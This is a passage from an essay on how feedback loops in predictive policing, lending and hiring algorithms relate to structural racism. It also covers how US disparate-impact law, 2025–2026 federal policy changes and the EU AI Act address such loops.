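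The phrase "structural racism" is easier to defend because it describes how institutions work together, without attributing racism to any one of them. In *What Does It Mean to Say "The Criminal Justice System Is Racist"?*, Wirts (2023) considers an account of institutional racism in which consistent racial disparities resemble the results of an intentional project. She rejects a purely individual explanation because it cannot account for how widespread anti-Black racism is in American criminal justice. A feedback loop can produce similarly consistent disparities without anyone intending them. It is reasonable to call the loop part of structural racism if it carries forward a disadvantage that other institutions also impose, and simply a feedback loop otherwise.

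### A loop that sends patrols to White neighbourhoods

The simulations of Baltimore help test these definitions. When Semsar and colleagues used all types of crime, PredPol's patrols mostly drifted towards White neighbourhoods. If this continued until White residents clearly had more than their share of police, the mechanism would be the same one that can burden Black residents, but the accounts of racism would classify it differently.

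| What makes a loop racist | Burdens Black residents, began with a clerical error | Burdens Black residents, began with racist policing | Burdens White residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill will | No | Perhaps | No |
| Harm to an unfairly disadvantaged race | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any racial inequality in the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row seems too broad, because it gives the same name to a lasting hierarchy and to a software fault that could have harmed either group. The middle row fits the usual meaning of "structural racism" best, and the distinction matters practically as well as morally. In McMillon's model, a gap that is not reinforced through other gaps fades once its cause is gone. Extra patrols in a wealthy White neighbourhood may lead to more arrests there, but if the residents keep their jobs, houses and schools, correcting the software should end most of the harm. In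 a poor Black neighbourhood, the same arrests may cost people work and credit, and those losses can continue after the patrols have moved.

Residents may also see the same number of patrols differently. Semsar and colleagues write that White communities often see the police as a source of safety, while in Black neighbourhoods the police cause fear and anxiety. Michelle Alexander writes that young Black people called the police presence there "The Occupation". After Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died in 2015 from injuries suffered in police custody in Baltimore, protesters objected both to heavy surveillance and to slow responses when Black residents called for help. A count of patrols cannot show whether a neighbourhood has too much policing, too little protection, or both.

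### Where the comparison holds

The comparison holds best for the mechanism. In both decision systems and structural racism, an earlier disparity can affect the evidence or opportunities that produce the next one, and the same mathematics describes when the disparity will fade. For any actual disparity, however, Bonilla-Silva's account of interests remains a rival explanation that no experiment with a model could rule out.

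Methods of detection carry over in part. An auditor can retrain two copies of a model on different records and compare them. Social researchers cannot do that with a city, so they have to measure the links one at a time or wait for a law or policy to change one of them. They can still ask, as auditors do, which outcomes an institution never observes. Auditors can learn from Reskin to ask what happens to people in other institutions after the decision.

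We can learn little about how a feedback loop began from how it behaves, so we need historical evidence to explain how a disparity started, whether the records belong to a police force or a bank.

Decision systems and structural racism differ most in how they can be remedied. If the invented lender made 100 loans to first-time borrowers and 8 of them defaulted, its estimate of their default rate would fall from 15 to about 9 per cent, below its cutoff, and the refusals would stop. Bonilla-Silva thinks that a society can end racial inequality only by removing its systemic roots, and he leaves open whether it could do so democratically. The lender's correction would still not compensate the people it had already refused. Compensation can be slow even when an organisation accepts that it owes something. In the Netherlands, a scandal over childcare benefits that involved an algorithm brought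 down the cabinet in January 2021. *AI Debris* notes that government reports from that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress.

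## Does discrimination law reach a disparity that no discriminatory person or rule produced?

American law can reach such a disparity, but usually only if someone identifies the practice that causes it. The federal government has been giving up such cases since April 2025, though private people can still bring some. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty specifically about feedback loops, but that duty will not apply before December 2027.

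### Treatment and impact

American courts distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, and the claimant has to show intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one racial group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

The Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination, and knowing about a disparity does not amount to intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court required proof that a government chose a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A police force that discovered a feedback loop in its patrols and left it in place to save money would probably not violate the Constitution under that standard.

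Disparate impact entered American law with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for the better jobs at a power plant in North Carolina, where it had openly confined Black workers to the lowest-paid department until 1965. Neither requirement measured the ability to learn a particular job, and white workers hired before the diploma rule were doing well without diplomas. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men.

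The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers. It said that good intentions do not excuse procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" against a minority and are unrelated to the job, and that a neutral practice may not "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination. Economists would call much of this disparity systemic, because it came from a diploma requirement and segregated schools had made diplomas harder for Black people to get.

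Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, now contains a three-step test, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a racial disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
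3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

### Which practice caused the disparity?

A loop inside one organisation may be easier to challenge than it seems. If a court applied the same three steps to the invented lender that refuses all first-time borrowers, the claimant would not need to prove that a loop exists. The refusal is an identifiable practice, and one year of applications would show whether it excludes more Black applicants than white ones.

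The feedback loop becomes important when the lender defends itself by citing its estimate of the refused applicants' risk of default. The claimant could reply that the lender can't check that estimate because it refuses these applicants, and propose that it lend to a few of them at random.

Whether exploration is "equally effective" depends on what it is compared with. In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, the exploring algorithm did slightly worse than the ordinary one but far better than the recruiters. An employer that already used the ordinary algorithm could argue that exploration would make it miss good candidates, but an employer that relied on its recruiters would have difficulty making that argument.

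Naming the practice is harder when several steps produce the disparity together. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery held most of the cannery jobs, while white workers held most of the others. The Supreme Court held that showing this contrast was not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practices responsible for it. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, Congress reversed another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement.

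Congress also made an exception that lets a court treat an employer's whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A claimant could argue that a hiring model, its cutoff and its retraining schedule cannot be separated. The employer could answer that an auditor can separate them by running the same files through archived versions of the model.

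That exception does not help when different organisations run the steps. Suppose a school, a training scheme and an employer each accept Black applicants at 90 per cent of the rate for white applicants. Black applicants then get through all three at 73 per cent of the white rate. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact, so a single employer that ran all three stages would have to explain the disparity, while three separate organisations would each be above the threshold.

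The Supreme Court took up causation again in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The Texas agency gave developers tax credits for building low-income housing. Between 1999 and 2008, it approved credits for 49.7 per cent of the proposed homes for non-elderly people in areas that were less than 10 per cent white, but for 37.4 per cent in areas that were at least 90 per cent white. A Dallas non-profit argued that these decisions kept the city segregated.

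The Court held that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, allows disparate-impact claims, but it required "robust causality". The law firm Orrick explains in *Supreme Court Upholds Disparate Impact Under Fair Housing Act* (2015) that a claim fails if the claimant cannot point to a policy of the defendant's that caused the disparity, and that defendants are not liable for "racial disparities they did not create". The trial court dismissed the Texas case the following year because the non-profit had objected to the agency's use of discretion in general without identifying a specific policy.

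This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power did not create the gap in schooling, yet it was liable for a requirement that turned the gap into a disparity in jobs. If "create" includes converting one disparity into another, the hypothetical lender is responsible for its refusals even if other lenders are why Black applicants lack credit histories. If a defendant must instead be the original source, the law does not reach most of the loops that Reskin describes, because each institution can attribute the disparity to the one before it.

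### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*). According to a White House fact sheet (2025), the order directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability. It also directs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes receiving federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the consequences differ from field to field.

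The gaps in the law's reach are probably greatest for policing. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a final rule that removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Private individuals had been unable to sue under those provisions since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so federal enforcement was the main way to use them. A police force that uses its own past records to assign patrols now faces little risk of federal liability unless someone can prove intentional discrimination.

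In employment, the statute, Title VII, has not changed, but the government now reads it much more narrowly. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that disparate-impact liability covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Under this reading, employers would not be liable for a feedback loop that nobody intended. The opinion also presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and requires claimants to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than external factors or the employer's other practices.

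Duke Power's tests might well have been lawful under this reading. The department could reply that the company's open segregation before 1965 made intent easy to infer, but then the case would no longer be a precedent for liability without intent.

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The opinion does not end private claims or claims under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Workers can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC, but they will have to pay for the statistical work themselves because the EEOC has stopped investigating such cases. In October 2026 the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record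 guidance*, 2026). Criminal records are one of the main ways biased policing can affect employment.

In lending, the answer depends on the kind of loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes that the test had been in the rules since 1977. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the statute, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Someone refused a small consumer loan has to rely on that statute, while a mortgage applicant can also use the Fair Housing Act, where *Inclusive Communities* still applies.

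The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed on 14 January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts (HUD notice, 2026). It does not appear to have issued a final rule. The law firm Nixon Peabody advises in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) that even if HUD issues one, housing providers will have to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects, because liability rests on Supreme Court precedent.

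Some states intend to fill the gap. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reported that fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued on 17 September 2026 that they would keep enforcing state and federal civil-rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. The executive order also tells the US Attorney General to consider whether federal authority overrides such state laws, so that question may end up in court as well.

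### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

European law's counterpart to disparate impact is "indirect discrimination", which the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids. It occurs when a neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The AI Act adds duties for developers that apply whether or not anyone has suffered discrimination.

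Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, which the Act describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures to mitigate any such loops. Another article requires developers to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

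It is unclear how much retraining counts as continuing to learn. A policing model that adds each day's records to its forecasts clearly counts. The invented lender, which fits a new model once a year, could argue that each version is a separate, finished product. A model that never changes falls outside this part of Article 15, even if its refusals leave people with worse credit files. The general duties to examine data and monitor performance would still apply to it.

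The Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. But the law enforcement entries mostly concern assessments of individual people, so the list may not cover place-based programs such as PredPol. That would be odd, since place-based policing is the best-known example of a feedback loop.

None of these duties applies yet. Developers of high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July, described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the date. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendment also gives organisations a wider legal basis for processing personal data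 to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier to compare racial groups, which European data-protection law otherwise restricts.

### What organisations have to measure

| Legal duty | What the organisation measures | When |
|---|---|---|
| Defending an American disparate-impact suit | The effect of a named practice on each racial group | For the period in dispute |
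| Federal selection guidelines of 1978 | The share of each group that gets the job | At least once a year |
| New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools | The rate at which the tool selects each group, or scores it highly | Within the year before use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Bias in the data, performance after release, and feedback loops if the system goes on learning | Throughout the system's life, once the duties apply |

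The American duties produce measurements of a disparity at one point in time, or at several. If a hiring tool selects 20 per cent of white applicants and 12 per cent of Black applicants every year, each yearly audit under the New York law will report a ratio of 0.6. The employer must publish the result, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require anyone to investigate why the ratio stays the same.

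The EU AI Act's duty to keep monitoring a system comes closer to a longitudinal audit, but it lets the developer choose the method. Article 15 does not mention random samples or comparison models, and an auditor may be unable to distinguish a feedback loop from biased labels without them. The Act also requires organisations to keep a system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months is too short for a lender that retrains once a year, because the lender could delete the records of one version's decisions before fitting the next.

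Some existing measurements may disappear in the United States. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. On 21 July 2026, the EEOC also voted to propose ending employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers. Morrissette (2026) objects in an opinion article, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, whose title states its main argument.

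Housing data have already become harder to get. HUD and the Justice Department refused to share their complaint data for NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), the first time they had done so since the series began in 1996. NFHA took the Justice Department's figures from the department's public website instead. The department and local fair-housing organisations together processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. Attempts to cut federal funding had forced some of those organisations to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, so complaints may have fallen partly because people had fewer places to file them.

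### Liability without fault

According to the Federalist Society's summary of *Inclusive Communities*, the majority justified liability without proof of intent partly because it lets people challenge unconscious prejudice and disguised discrimination that are hard to prove directly. This argument does not justify liability for a feedback loop that involves no prejudice. In *Griggs*, the Court gave a broader reason, that Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

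Limiting liability to intended discrimination also gives the organisation that runs a model little incentive to test for a feedback loop, and may even make it safer not to know. The organisation has the records needed for that test, while a rejected applicant sees only one decision.

The main argument against disparate-impact liability comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, which says that nearly every job requirement affects some groups differently, so employers who fear lawsuits will hire by race to make their numbers match. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit.

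Courts would create pressure for quotas if they looked only at the final rates. A lender could then protect itself most easily by approving both groups at the same rate, which lowered Black borrowers' average credit score in some of the simulations by Liu and colleagues. But loops can be corrected without using race, as with the exploring algorithm in hiring and the correction to the urn model of policing. A rule that let organisations defend themselves by showing that they had tested for loops and corrected them would create less pressure for quotas than one based only on rates.

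Some people also think it unfair to hold one company responsible for disadvantages that others caused. Title VII partly accommodates this view. Courts can order an employer to change a practice and pay lost wages, but they cannot award compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact alone. Matthew, who doubts that prolonging an injustice is racist, could consistently support such limited remedies.

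A pending Supreme Court case could make corrections riskier. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, say the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy for four selective middle schools to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. A court dismissed their suit because Asian Americans were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. As Balingit reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm when it claims that a neutral policy targeted it. If proof of such harm is not required, an organisation that changes its data collection to help Black applicants may face a claim of intentional discrimination even if no other group falls behind. An organisation that makes the same change to correct an inaccurate estimate should be safer, but many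 organisations will have both reasons.
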